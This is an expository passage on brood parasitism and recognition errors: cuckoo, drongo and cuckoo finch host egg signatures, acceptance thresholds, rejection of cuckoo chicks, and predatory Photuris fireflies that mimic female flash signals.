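Differences between populations of one species are harder to interpret. Davies and Brooke found little rejection among wagtails and pipits in Iceland, where cuckoos do not parasitise them, and first took this for a genetic difference. Later work on reed warblers made Davies less sure. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 2 to 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests at which warblers rejected odd model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. This drop was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting their behaviour to the risk. Selection may have favoured this flexibility, since rejection has drawbacks when there are no cuckoos.

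North American cowbirds offer better evidence that defences take time to evolve. The brown-headed cowbird has long parasitised birds of grassland and scrub, but met many forest species only after people cleared the forests. Davies cites an analysis in which old hosts rejected cowbird eggs more than new hosts did, even after allowing for how much harm a cowbird chick does to each species.

To test whether rejection by hosts leads cuckoos to evolve better egg mimicry, Davies and Brooke compared the eggs of different strains of common cuckoo, each of which specialises in one host. Where the host rejected odd eggs, its cuckoos laid a reasonably good match. The exception was the dunnock, a small brown songbird that lays plain turquoise eggs and rejected nothing. Its cuckoos lay pale brown, densely spotted eggs, so, as expected, mimicry had not improved where the host did not discriminate.

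A matching egg does not prove that the host is choosy, however. The greater honeyguide, an African brood parasite, lays eggs about the same size and shape as the little bee-eater's, yet bee-eaters accept almost any egg. Yong (2013), in *Parasitic Bird Fights Evolutionary Arms Race… With Itself*, describes experiments by Claire Spottiswoode in which visiting honeyguides punctured an odd-looking egg at least twice as often as the others in the nest. Honeyguides apparently evolved matching eggs to protect them from rival honeyguides. Davies considered this explanation for the common cuckoo and found it weaker than host rejection. A second cuckoo visited only 14% of parasitised reed warbler nests, while the warblers themselves rejected odd eggs at 69% of nests.

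The third move is the egg signature, an appearance that is constant across one female's eggs but differs between females. A host with a signature can learn what her own eggs look like and reject any that differ. In 1999 Davies thought it was still unclear whether signatures had evolved against cuckoos or against females of the same species that lay in each other's nests. In *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015) measured how much information nine aspects of colour, brightness and pattern could carry about which female had laid an egg, and found more in species that brood parasites use as hosts. A signature carries most information when its features vary independently. If every brown egg were also blotched, a female could learn nothing from the blotches that she hadn't already learned from the colour.

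### How good the cuckoo's copies are

Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, asked whether signatures still work against a parasite whose copies are nearly perfect. They studied drongo nests in 2009–2011 and 2019 across about 3,500 hectares of woodland and farmland in the Choma district of southern Zambia. Of 196 nests, 17.3% held a cuckoo egg, and the yearly rate ranged from 10.3% to 25.9%. The true rate was probably higher, because drongos may have removed some cuckoo eggs before anyone found the nest.

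Drongo eggs range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Each female drongo lays one type all her life. Cuckoos as a population lay the same range of eggs, and the field team sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

Humans can't reliably judge by eye what a drongo sees, so Lund and colleagues modelled the bird's vision. They measured how much light an egg's background colour reflects at each wavelength from 300 to 700 nanometres, which includes some ultraviolet. They then calculated how strongly that light would stimulate the cones, the cells in a bird's eye that register colour and brightness. They used the cone sensitivities of the Indian peafowl, which has violet-sensitive vision, as drongos do. They compared eggs in units called just noticeable differences, where two colours less than one unit apart should look the same. The average cuckoo egg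 and the average drongo egg were 0.12 units apart in colour and 0.56 in brightness.

Markings matched almost as well. Computer analysis of photographs found no significant difference between cuckoo and drongo eggs in the number, average size or contrast of the markings. But markings covered more of the shell on cuckoo eggs, probably because cuckoos lay blotched eggs more often than drongos do.

Small differences in several features could together distinguish cuckoo eggs from drongo eggs, so Lund and colleagues also used a discriminant function analysis, a statistical classifier that finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups. It assigned 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs to the right species, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A version that used the same data in a more condensed form did no better than chance. A similar classifier correctly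 identified 87.2% of the eggs of the cuckoo finch, a brood parasite whose eggs mimic those of its hosts less accurately.

A drongo that relied on such a rule would reject 65% of cuckoo eggs but also 33% of its own, or about one egg from every unparasitised clutch of three. If drongos detect cuckoo eggs reliably, they must use some information that the classifier lacked.

### What drongos reject

To find out how drongos decide which eggs to reject, Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in a drongo's nest with another female drongo's egg, as a stand-in for a cuckoo's. They did this 114 times and watched each nest for four days. The foreign egg disappeared in 76 cases and stayed in 38. In six cases one of the drongo's own eggs disappeared, either instead of the foreign egg or along with it.

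Drongos are choosier than these figures suggest, because the researchers picked foreign eggs that resembled the clutch where possible. They needed enough acceptances to see how accepted eggs differed from rejected ones. They estimated that drongos would have accepted only about 10 of 114 eggs chosen at random.

They then compared two statistical models of the decision. One used the differences between the foreign egg and the host's egg in three separate traits: the coverage of the markings, their contrast and their number. The other combined five measurements of pattern into a single distance. If x₁ to x₅ are the measurements of the host's egg and y₁ to y₅ those of the foreign egg, the distance is

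D = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²].

The overall distance predicted rejection slightly better than the separate traits did. It accounted for 29.6% of the variation in the drongos' responses, compared with 27.2% for the separate traits, so most of the variation remained unexplained. Adding background colour did not improve either model. A large overall distance can come from a big difference in any one measurement, so the result suggests that drongos use different features in different nests. One cuckoo egg may have too many spots for its clutch, while another may have the right number but too little contrast.

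Lund and colleagues used the distance model to estimate how often drongos would reject real cuckoo eggs. They drew a cuckoo egg and a drongo egg at random from their measurements, calculated D and used it to predict the chance of rejection. Over 1,000 such pairings, the predicted rejection rate was 93.7%. When they instead assumed that every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%. The difference comes from variation among eggs within each species, because each species' average egg is the same in both calculations.

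The second rate assumes that drongos which all laid identical eggs would judge foreign eggs as strictly as real drongos do. If a female's eggs looked the same as other females' eggs and the cuckoo's, such strictness would bring little benefit, and selection would probably relax it. The advantage of signatures may therefore be larger than the difference between 35.9% and 93.7%.

### Why a good forgery fails in most nests

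Suppose, to simplify, that drongos lay ten equally common types of egg, and that cuckoos lay perfect copies of all ten in the same proportions. Someone sorting a mixed pile of these eggs by species could only guess, because each type is as likely to come from a cuckoo as from a drongo. A female drongo has an easier task, because she only needs to tell whether an egg is of her own type, and nine in ten cuckoo eggs are not. In terms of the acceptance threshold, an egg that differs from the rest of her clutch is very common among cuckoo eggs and very rare among her own, so the ratio d/g is huge.

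More generally, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of drongos that lay each type, and q₁, q₂ and so on the shares of cuckoo eggs of each type. A cuckoo egg laid in a random nest then matches with probability

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

If n egg types are equally common among drongos, the chance that a cuckoo egg matches its host's type is 1/n, whichever types the cuckoos lay. An acceptance rate of 6.3% corresponds to about sixteen equally common types, although real drongo eggs vary continuously.

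If one type of egg is more common than the rest, cuckoos that copy it do best. Drongos that lay that type are then deceived most often, and females with rarer eggs raise more young. This is frequency-dependent selection again, and it tends to keep the eggs varied. The defence also requires each female to lay eggs that look alike. If her own eggs varied as much as the population's, she would have to accept eggs that looked very different from each other or throw out some of her own.

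Better copying can therefore help the cuckoo only a little. Drongos would reject even most real drongo eggs from other females, about 91% by the estimate from the swapping experiments. Lund, writing in African Birdlife (2024), notes that drongos need not be especially good at spotting tiny differences, because most cuckoo eggs are laid among eggs that look quite different.

A cuckoo could avoid rejection by laying in nests whose eggs match her own. African cuckoos do not seem to do this, since drongo nests often contain badly matched cuckoo eggs that soon vanish. Most other brood parasites also appear to lay at random among the nests available. One exception is a population of common cuckoos in north-eastern China that lays blue eggs. Its hosts, Daurian redstarts, lay either pink or blue eggs, and the cuckoos favour nests with blue ones. Choosing a matching nest is harder with drongos. If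 only one nest in sixteen matched, a cuckoo would have to inspect about sixteen nests at the right stage for every egg she laid, and each would have aggressive owners.

### How the cuckoo survives

African cuckoos are predicted to lose nearly all their eggs to rejection by drongos and nest failure. Lund and colleagues assumed that a female lays 20 eggs a season. At a rejection rate of 93.7%, drongos would accept 1.26 of them. Only 20.2% of drongo nests at the site survive predators and other accidents until the chicks leave, which leaves about 0.25 fledglings per female per season. By the same method, a common cuckoo that laid 20 eggs would produce 5.4. Davies gives the common cuckoo's average as eight eggs a season, and if African cuckoos laid that few, each female would produce only about 0.1 fledglings.

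On the higher estimate, a female that lives eight or nine years would raise about two young. They would replace her and her mate only if both survived to breed, which is unlikely for young birds. Yet the African cuckoo is fairly common across much of sub-Saharan Africa.

Part of the answer may be that the estimated rejection rate of 94% is wrong. It is based on only 28 independent cuckoo eggs, on simulated pairings, and on how drongos treated other drongos' eggs. A small error would matter a great deal, because the cuckoo's success depends on the few eggs that drongos accept. If the true rate were 87%, she would raise twice as many young. The true rate could also be higher than 94%, because drongos sometimes see the cuckoo at the nest, and because cuckoo eggs often have a blunter wide end than the drongo eggs used in the tests.

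The survey found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of drongo nests. If these had all been accepted eggs, a 6.3% acceptance rate would imply that cuckoos laid nearly three eggs for every drongo nest. Many of the eggs must therefore have been ones that drongos had not yet rejected, which suggests that the simulation is not wildly wrong in this respect.

African cuckoos may also have evolved to live long and produce few young. This would help them cope with a low rate of success, but a population still shrinks if its females produce fewer than two young that live to breed. The quality of drongos as foster parents can explain only part of why the cuckoos keep using them. Attwood and colleagues found that 20.2% of drongo nests survived, against 13.7% for tchagras and 9.8% for dark-capped bulbuls, which nest in similar places at the same time of year. But if bulbuls can rear cuckoo chicks, a cuckoo whose 20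 eggs were all accepted by bulbuls would produce about two young a season, nearly eight times as many as with drongos. Davies mentions that bulbuls accept the plain white eggs of another African cuckoo species, although their own are spotted.

A more promising explanation is that drongos at Choma may be unusually well defended, and that cuckoos raised by less discriminating drongos elsewhere may keep arriving to replace those that fail. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure-Winged Magpies* (2025) documents similar differences between populations of another host. No one has yet measured rejection by drongos at enough sites to test the idea.

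The losses might also be temporary. Lund suggested in Daily Maverick's *The curious case of forgeries of an avian nature* (2023) that if African cuckoos became rare, selection on drongos to reject eggs would weaken and cuckoos could recover. Davies describes a mathematical model by Takasu and colleagues in which rejection spreads, cuckoos decline, and the host population can settle at a mixture of rejecters and accepters. How fast drongos would reduce their defences is uncertain. The reed warblers at Wicken Fen did so within about a decade, but other hosts have kept the ability to recognise foreign eggs over many generations without parasites.

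## Cuckoo finch eggs and cuckoo chicks: the cost of rejecting one's own

A bird that throws out odd-looking eggs will sometimes throw out one of its own. These false rejections are the main drawback of detecting brood parasites, and a host can usually make fewer of them only by accepting more parasite eggs. Researchers have an unusual chance to measure both errors in the hosts of the cuckoo finch, which parasitises four related species whose eggs vary in different ways.

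The cuckoo finch shares the Choma district of southern Zambia with the drongos and African cuckoos. Its hosts there are small warblers: the tawny-flanked prinia, the zitting cisticola, the croaking cisticola and the red-faced cisticola. Separate maternal lineages of cuckoo finch specialise in different hosts and mimic their eggs. A host that accepts a cuckoo finch egg almost always loses its whole brood. All four hosts, like drongos, have evolved egg signatures, so a cuckoo finch egg that matches one female's clutch stands out in most other nests.

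### Forty years of prinia eggs

Prinia eggs can be white, blue, brick red or olive green, with many kinds of markings, and each female lays one type all her life. Cuckoo finch eggs vary over a similar range, but the females do not seek out nests with matching eggs. As with drongos, frequency-dependent selection should favour whichever prinia egg types are currently rare, so the eggs of both species should keep changing.

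*Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2012) compared old and recent eggs from a single area to look for this change. John Colebrook-Robjent, a local collector, gathered the old eggs between 1969 and 2002, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. The recent eggs came from 2007–2009. The colour comparison covered 128 old and 304 recent prinia eggs, and 30 old and 58 recent cuckoo finch eggs. It used a model of bird vision, as in the drongo study.

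Egg colours had become more varied in both species. After allowing for the larger recent samples, prinia eggs covered 3.8 times as much of the range of colours birds can see as before, and cuckoo finch eggs 3.9 times as much. Olive eggs had become more common among prinias, while cuckoo finches had switched from laying mostly red eggs to mostly blue ones.

Comparisons of old and recent eggs suggest that cuckoo finch eggs were changing colour to follow prinia eggs. The old prinia eggs were closer in colour to the old cuckoo finch eggs than to the recent cuckoo finch eggs. The recent prinia eggs were also closer to the cuckoo finch eggs of their own time, but this difference was small and usually no longer significant when Spottiswoode and Stevens equalised the sample sizes. The two species' eggs matched less closely in the recent sample than in the old one, so prinia eggs may have been diversifying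 faster than cuckoo finch eggs could follow.

Such rapid change cannot continue in one direction for long, because shells contain few pigments and eggs of extreme colours may attract predators or overheat. Spottiswoode and Stevens suggest that egg colours change in cycles. Neither species laid eggs of the average colour. If parasites keep following hosts towards more extreme colours, a prinia that lays average-coloured eggs will eventually have few imitators, and selection will favour a return to that colour.

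The evidence is a correlation, with no population free of cuckoo finches for comparison. Museum eggs can fade, but fading is unlikely to explain a switch from red to blue. Snakes, the main predators of prinia eggs, hunt largely by smell and heat, so they are unlikely to have made the colours more varied.

Later work found a similar arms race in egg markings. In a 2023 study of imperfect mimicry, Dixit and colleagues measured the complexity of the patterns on 414 prinia and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns, so a cuckoo finch should benefit from laying more complex eggs, and a prinia from keeping its own more complex than the cuckoo finch's. Complexity rose by an estimated 16% between the eggs of 1970–2002 and those of 2012–2020, with no detectable difference in rate between the species. A statistical classifier using only complexity assigned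 72% of the old eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species, so cuckoo finch eggs had not become measurably harder to distinguish by this trait.

### Why a stricter threshold has a price

Varied eggs help a prinia only if she rejects eggs that differ from her own, and she has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Suppose she judges eggs by one trait, such as blueness, and rejects any egg that is more than a set distance from her own average. One unit of distance is the standard deviation of her own eggs, so about two thirds of them lie within one unit of the average. Suppose also that her eggs and foreign eggs both follow a normal bell curve around the same average, but foreign eggs vary four times as widely. These invented numbers give the following error rates.

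| Distance at which she rejects an egg | Own eggs rejected | Foreign eggs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 1% | 47% |
| 3.0 | 0.3% | 55% |

A stricter female catches more foreign eggs but loses more of her own. She can do better on both counts only if the eggs themselves change, with her own becoming more alike or other females' becoming more different from hers. But these two changes tend to conflict. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* that where eggs differ more between females, they also tend to differ more within a clutch, probably because of how birds produce shell colours and markings.

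A host can also damage its own eggs while ejecting a foreign one, even when it tells them apart correctly. In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo host coevolution*, a field study of a common cuckoo host, the birds broke some of their own eggs in 3.5% of successful ejections. That is a small loss compared with a whole brood, so for hosts that can lift a foreign egg out cleanly, the larger risk is probably removing the wrong egg.

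The best threshold depends on how much eggs vary. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three cuckoo finch hosts and found that the one with the most variable eggs discriminated least finely, while the one with the least variable eggs discriminated most finely. This makes sense if variable eggs and fine discrimination can partly replace each other. Where most foreign eggs look very different from a female's own, she can use a tolerant threshold that still catches many of them and lets her keep more of her own eggs.

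### Eggs that fall into categories

The zitting cisticola is less likely than the other hosts to accept a cuckoo finch egg or to reject one of its own. Its eggs fall into six categories, with few in between. They are blue or white, with pale speckles, dark speckles or pale blotches. Prinia and red-faced cisticola eggs vary continuously, and croaking cisticola eggs have two distinct background colours but markings that vary continuously.

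Dixit and colleagues tested all four species between 2018 and 2023 using the same method as for the drongos, replacing one of the host's eggs with another female's. They did this at 90 zitting cisticola nests, 157 prinia nests, 58 red-faced cisticola nests and 50 croaking cisticola nests.

Zitting cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that belonged to a different category from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 in the same category. They nearly always decided within a day, while the other hosts sometimes took several days. Differences in colour, marking size and marking darkness accounted for 70% of the variation in their responses, compared with 36% for the best model of prinia behaviour.

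In these tests zitting cisticolas accepted 40% of foreign eggs, and the other species about half. But the zitting cisticolas' task was unusually hard because the researchers had to use whatever eggs were available, and 42% of the foreign eggs matched the host's category. Chance would give about 17% if all six categories were equally common. Dixit and colleagues therefore paired host clutches at random with real cuckoo finch eggs and used the birds' observed behaviour to predict how many they would accept. They estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2% of cuckoo finch eggs and prinias 34.7%. The estimate for zitting cisticolas is close to the result of a simple calculation. If one foreign egg in six matches, and the birds accept 35 in 38 matching eggs and 1 in 52 others, they will accept about 17% overall.

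Zitting cisticolas missed few deceptions, and they also rarely rejected their own eggs. They made only one false rejection in 90 experiments, the lowest rate of the four species. Dixit and colleagues also predicted false rejection rates from the differences between eggs in the same clutch. The predicted rate for zitting cisticolas was 11.0%, still the lowest but only just below the rate for croaking cisticolas.

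Zitting cisticolas made one error in 90 nests, far below the predicted rate of 11%. They may recognise their own eggs by features that nobody measured. Or a foreign egg may draw a host's attention away from a slightly odd egg of its own, in which case hosts might make more false rejections in nests without a foreign egg. The experiments could not test this, because every test nest contained a foreign egg.

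### How categories can lower both errors

Dixit and colleagues used computer simulations to test whether the shape of the variation could explain the result. They compared two populations with the same average egg and the same overall amount of variation. Eggs in one population followed a single bell curve, while eggs in the other formed two clusters with few in between. Each host laid three eggs, half the nests received a parasite egg, and the parasites' eggs varied in the same way as the hosts'.

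Hosts in both populations first used a distance threshold, like the prinia in the worked example. On a scale of blueness, for example, half the females might lay eggs near 0 and half near 10, with neither group spreading more than 2 units from its centre. A female at 0 who rejects eggs more than 3 units from her own already rejects all the eggs near 10. If she relaxes her threshold to 7, she still rejects them, because there are almost no eggs in the gap between the groups. She keeps more of her own unusual eggs and accepts very few extra parasite eggs. If egg colours followed a single bell curve instead, every increase in her threshold would let in more parasite eggs.

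In the simulation, clustered eggs gave hosts more surviving young at intermediate thresholds. At any given threshold, hosts in both populations rejected the same share of their own eggs, since this depends only on the variation within a clutch. Hosts with clustered eggs did better because they missed fewer parasites. Clustering could also reduce false rejections, because selection should favour a more tolerant threshold where tolerance lets in few parasites.

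Hosts may also ignore distance and accept only eggs that belong to the same category as their own. As with the drongos' egg types, if there are n equally common categories, a parasite egg has a 1/n chance of matching. If parasites lay in a share P of nests, a share P/n of all nests will therefore contain an accepted parasite egg. When half the nests are parasitised, that is a quarter of all nests with two categories and one in twelve with six. A host that follows this rule never rejects her own eggs, provided they all belong to one category.

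The population with continuous variation could achieve the same 25% only with a strict threshold. With the variation within clutches used in the simulation, a host applying that threshold would reject about a third of her own eggs that she inspected. This comparison favours the clustered population, however, because Dixit and colleagues gave it no variation within clutches in this version of the simulation. Its lack of false rejections therefore follows from an assumption. Field data suggest the assumption is reasonable for zitting cisticolas, which almost always treated eggs of their own category as their own.

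### What remains of the trade-off

Categories reduce the trade-off between accepting foreign eggs and rejecting one's own, but do not remove it. A zitting cisticola nearly always accepts a foreign egg of the same category as her own. To detect it, she would have to act on small differences within the category, and she would then risk rejecting her own eggs, as prinias do. More categories would make a match less likely, but if they were so similar that a female's unusual eggs fell into the next category, she would again risk rejecting her own.

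Selection may also erode categories, even though the whole population benefits from them. If all cuckoo finches lay either blue or white eggs, a cisticola that lays eggs of an intermediate colour has no good imitators and should do well. Her descendants would gradually fill the gap that made the categories useful. Dixit and colleagues suggest this as one reason why prinias and red-faced cisticolas lack categories. They do not know whether zitting cisticolas will lose theirs. Categories may last longer if a few genes with large effects control the trait, since intermediate eggs would seldom arise.

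Four species are too few to prove that categories cause the low error rates, since zitting cisticolas might differ from the other hosts in some other way. But the most obvious alternatives would explain only one of the two low error rates. Keener discrimination should lead hosts to accept fewer foreign eggs but reject more of their own, and so should greater variation in a species' eggs both between and within clutches.

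### Thresholds that move with experience

A host's best threshold also depends on how common parasites are. The biologist H. K. Reeve set out this idea in 1989 in what is now called the optimal acceptance threshold model. An animal should place its threshold where the risk of accepting a harmful stranger balances the risk of rejecting a desirable partner or its own offspring, and move it when either risk changes. The threshold formula for detection follows the same logic.

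Suppose that, for the imaginary prinia, accepting a foreign egg does three times as much harm as rejecting one of her own. If one egg in twenty is foreign, her best threshold is about 2.6 units, at which she rejects 0.9% of her own eggs and accepts 49% of foreign ones. If one egg in five is foreign, her best threshold falls to about 1.9 units, at which she rejects 5.9% of her own eggs and accepts 36% of foreign ones. A well-adapted host should therefore reject more of her own eggs when parasites are common.

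A host cannot know the parasitism rate directly, but a strange egg in her nest is good evidence that parasites are nearby. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine-Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether hosts use this evidence. They studied grey bushchats, small songbirds that lay blue eggs, at a site in Yunnan in south-western China where common cuckoos parasitise 13–26% of bushchat nests.

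Fourteen of 15 bushchats rejected a white egg from another species, the white-rumped munia, but only 1 of 18 others rejected a blue clay egg about the size of their own. Another 11 birds received a blue clay egg after rejecting a white one, and six of them rejected the blue egg too. Birds that had just rejected an obvious foreign egg were thus about ten times as likely to reject a less obvious one.

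The result fits a threshold that tightens after parasitism, but timing could also explain it. Birds that had already rejected a white egg received the blue one later in incubation, when they had had longer to learn what their own eggs looked like. Li and colleagues had no group that received only a blue egg at this later stage, and too few birds accepted a white egg to show whether seeing one, without rejecting it, was enough to tighten the threshold. However, theory predicts that rejection becomes less valuable later in incubation, since a cuckoo egg that arrives late may never hatch. The results also cover only foreign eggs, so they don't show whether the more suspicious bushchats lost more of their own.

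*Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports an experiment on American robins that dealt with the timing problem by giving every bird an egg first. Some robins received a model resembling the egg of the brown-headed cowbird, their local brood parasite, and others a model resembling a robin's egg. All then received a deep blue egg, which they rejected in 18 of 23 cases after the cowbird-like egg and in 9 of 20 after the robin-like one. The effect is smaller than in bushchats, but the comparison is better controlled.

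Some hosts respond to the direction in which an egg's colour differs from that of their own eggs, not just the size of the difference. Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, added painted eggs to 52 robin nests in New York State and 82 Eurasian blackbird nests in the Czech Republic. Robins rejected about 78% of eggs that were browner than their own but less than 1% of those that were more blue-green. Blackbirds rejected about 87% of the browner eggs and 66% of the more blue-green ones.

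This bias makes sense for robins because cowbird eggs are browner than their own. A brownish egg is likely to be foreign, while an unusually blue-green one is more likely to be the robin's. By tolerating unusually blue-green eggs, a robin avoids rejecting its own without accepting many more cowbird eggs. This explanation is less secure for the blackbirds, since cuckoos do not parasitise that urban population.

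### Why hosts feed cuckoo chicks

Many hosts that inspect eggs closely will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. Davies points out that a young common cuckoo has a much brighter and redder mouth than its hosts' nestlings, yet even hosts that reject odd eggs never reject the chick. The host seems able to see the difference, but it loses its whole brood by not acting on it.

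Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, proposed that the error of rejecting one's own young could explain this. His model assumes that parents learn what their offspring look like from their first breeding attempt. This works fairly well for eggs. A first-time breeder with a cuckoo egg in her nest also sees her own eggs, so she may learn to accept both types, but she will not reject her own later.

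Chicks are different because a newly hatched common cuckoo pushes everything else out of the nest. A first-time parent with a cuckoo would see only the cuckoo chick and learn that its own offspring look like cuckoos. In later years it would reject its own chicks as foreign. Biologists call this misimprinting.

A simplified calculation shows how serious the problem is. Let r be the share of broods taken over by cuckoos, V the value of a normal brood, and R what a parent recovers by abandoning a cuckoo chick, for instance through another breeding attempt. A parent whose first brood was its own, which has probability 1 − r, gains R in each later brood that contains a cuckoo. A parent whose first brood was a cuckoo, which has probability r, loses V in each later brood that is its own. Compared with a parent that accepts every chick, a parent that learns gains on average, per later brood,

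(1 − r)rR − r(1 − r)V = r(1 − r)(R − V).

Whatever the parasitism rate, learning to recognise chicks reduces the average number of young a parent raises if rejecting a cuckoo chick gains fewer young than a normal brood produces. The gain is usually much smaller, because the parent's own brood is dead by the time it can reject a lone cuckoo chick. If cuckoos take one brood in five, a normal brood produces three young and a replacement attempt produces one, learning to recognise chicks loses an average of 0.32 young per later brood. Now suppose the parent learns to recognise eggs instead, and saves two young each time it rejects a cuckoo egg. A parent that has wrongly learned a cuckoo egg as its own then does no worse than one that accepts everything, and learning gains an average of 0.32 young per later brood.

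By the same argument, hosts should be more likely to recognise foreign chicks when the parasite grows up beside the host's young. The parents then see their own chicks even in a parasitised first brood, and can save most of that brood by rejecting the parasite. Lotem wrote that most known cases of chick discrimination came from such hosts. However, *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts of nonevicting avian brood parasites be favored?* describes a general absence of chick rejection among hosts of parasites that do not evict the host's young.

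Lotem's argument applies only to hosts that learn to recognise their young, because a host with an inborn idea of its young cannot misimprint. *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo host coevolution* gives evidence for learning. In two experiments, earlier exposure to its own eggs changed how a host responded to foreign ones, and birds breeding in mid-season, which included more young females, were more likely to accept cuckoo eggs. But Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that first-year breeders in many species already reject foreign eggs, and that studies have usually found no effect of a female's age.

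Hosts could also reject cuckoo chicks without recognising them. Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, accepted that learned recognition would be too harmful for common cuckoo hosts and looked for a defence that did not need it. A parent might stop feeding any brood that takes longer than usual to leave the nest. Young cuckoos grow up slowly, so a parent following this rule would reject them even without knowing what its own chicks should look like. But it would also desert its own chicks if they grew too slowly. Grim and colleagues reported that reed warblers deserted about 15% of common cuckoo chicks.

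### Hosts that reject cuckoo chicks

Some hosts do abandon cuckoo chicks that have killed the rest of the brood. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reports a study of superb fairy-wrens in Australia. The wrens abandoned 40% of nests that held a lone chick of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specialises in fairy-wrens. They abandoned every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which parasitises them only occasionally, but never deserted their own broods.

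The wrens cannot simply have been abandoning any nest with only one chick in it, because they treated the two cuckoos differently. This difference suggests that Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo has evolved a better imitation of the host's chicks because fairy-wrens reject poor ones. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) reviews later observations and experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

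Fairy-wrens seem to avoid part of the misimprinting problem by teaching their embryos an identifying call, as Yong (2012) describes in *Fairy wrens teach secret passwords to their unborn chicks*. The hatched chicks use the call when they beg, and parents may abandon a chick that does not know it. This gives the parents a standard that does not depend on how the first chick in their nest looked or sounded.

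Cuckoo chicks can respond by changing their calls. A newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo begs much like a fairy-wren chick. When researchers moved such chicks to the nests of another species, the buff-rumped thornbill, their calls gradually changed to closely resemble those of young thornbills, according to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*. A chick that can learn this way could deceive several host species if it survives long enough to adjust.

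Gerygones, small songbirds of Australia and the surrounding region, can use a more drastic defence. Grim describes two studies in which they picked up living cuckoo chicks in their beaks and threw them out of the nest. In one study, parents also ejected their own chicks by mistake. The other found no such errors, but its sample was small.

A gerygone that removes the cuckoo before it can push out the other chicks saves the current brood, so R comes close to V. In the nests Grim reviews, the cuckoos hatched shortly after the host's chicks, so the parents had at least a brief chance to see their own young first. Lotem's objection is therefore much weaker here, whether or not the birds learn.

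Gerygones probably recognise cuckoo chicks by sight. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that fan-tailed gerygones usually eject a cuckoo chick within 24 hours of hatching, whereas begging calls have no definite structure until the chick is three or four days old. Young gerygones have dense white down over much of the body, while the cuckoo chicks have sparser, bristly down.

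Successful egg rejection may prevent hosts from evolving a defence against chicks. Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, asked why hosts so rarely reject chicks, and in a later review he called this explanation the rarer-enemy effect. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and hosts reject 90% of the cuckoo eggs, only 2% of nests will contain a cuckoo chick, and the benefit of recognising chicks will be a tenth of what it would be if hosts accepted every egg. The harm from mistakenly rejecting even a few of their own chicks could outweigh that benefit. This may explain why drongos, which appear to reject most cuckoo eggs, feed the chicks that hatch from the rest.

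The same reasoning predicts chick rejection in hosts whose egg defences fail, and the known cases fit. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo easily evades fairy-wrens' defences during laying. Gerygones accept naturally laid cuckoo eggs, perhaps because the eggs are dark and hard to see inside a domed nest. Grim adds that chick rejection may be more common than the literature suggests, since few researchers have followed parasitised nests until the young leave, and parents that feed a cuckoo less are harder to notice than parents that throw out an egg.

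Dunnocks are harder to explain. They accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own, so egg rejection does not protect them from cuckoo chicks, yet they raise the chicks too. They may have had too little time to evolve a defence. Or perhaps they would have to learn what their chicks look like, in which case Lotem's calculation would still apply and they would lose less by accepting every chick.

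## Males lured by false females: fireflies and orchids

A male insect looking for a mate may court something that is not a female if he trusts too easily, but if he is too wary he may pass up a real one, much as a bird may throw out its own chick. Certain predatory fireflies and several hundred species of orchid lure males by imitating female signals. The firefly eats the male, while a male fooled by an orchid usually loses only time and sometimes sperm. By the life-dinner principle, male fireflies should therefore be much better at detecting false females than the wasps that visit orchids.

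### Fireflies that answer other species' males

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* fly low at night, flashing in a pattern that differs between species. A female perched in the vegetation answers a male of her own species with a flash after a set delay. He turns towards her, and the two keep exchanging flashes until he lands nearby and walks to her.

Females of another firefly genus, *Photuris*, also answer *Photinus* males, and eat those they can catch. Naturalists suspected this before Lloyd reported seeing it in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965). He was searching for *Photinus* females by imitating the males with a pocket flashlight, and five times *Photuris* females replied. One in Virginia answered 5.5 seconds after his flash, the usual delay for females of the *Photinus* species he was looking for. One in Illinois, at a site of a different species, answered after 2.2 seconds,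 the usual delay for that species.

Lloyd watched another *Photuris* female in Florida for half an hour. She answered twelve passing males, and all were at least partly drawn to her. One flew into a stream and two into the grass below her. Eight came within a metre before she stopped answering. The last landed about seven centimetres away, and she caught him. Lloyd had first noticed her because her flash looked brighter and greener than usual. She dimmed it greatly as males came near, which may have hidden this flaw in the copy. He later used his flashlight to reproduce the reply of a different *Photuris* female, and it attracted several of the *Photinus* males he tested, but not all.

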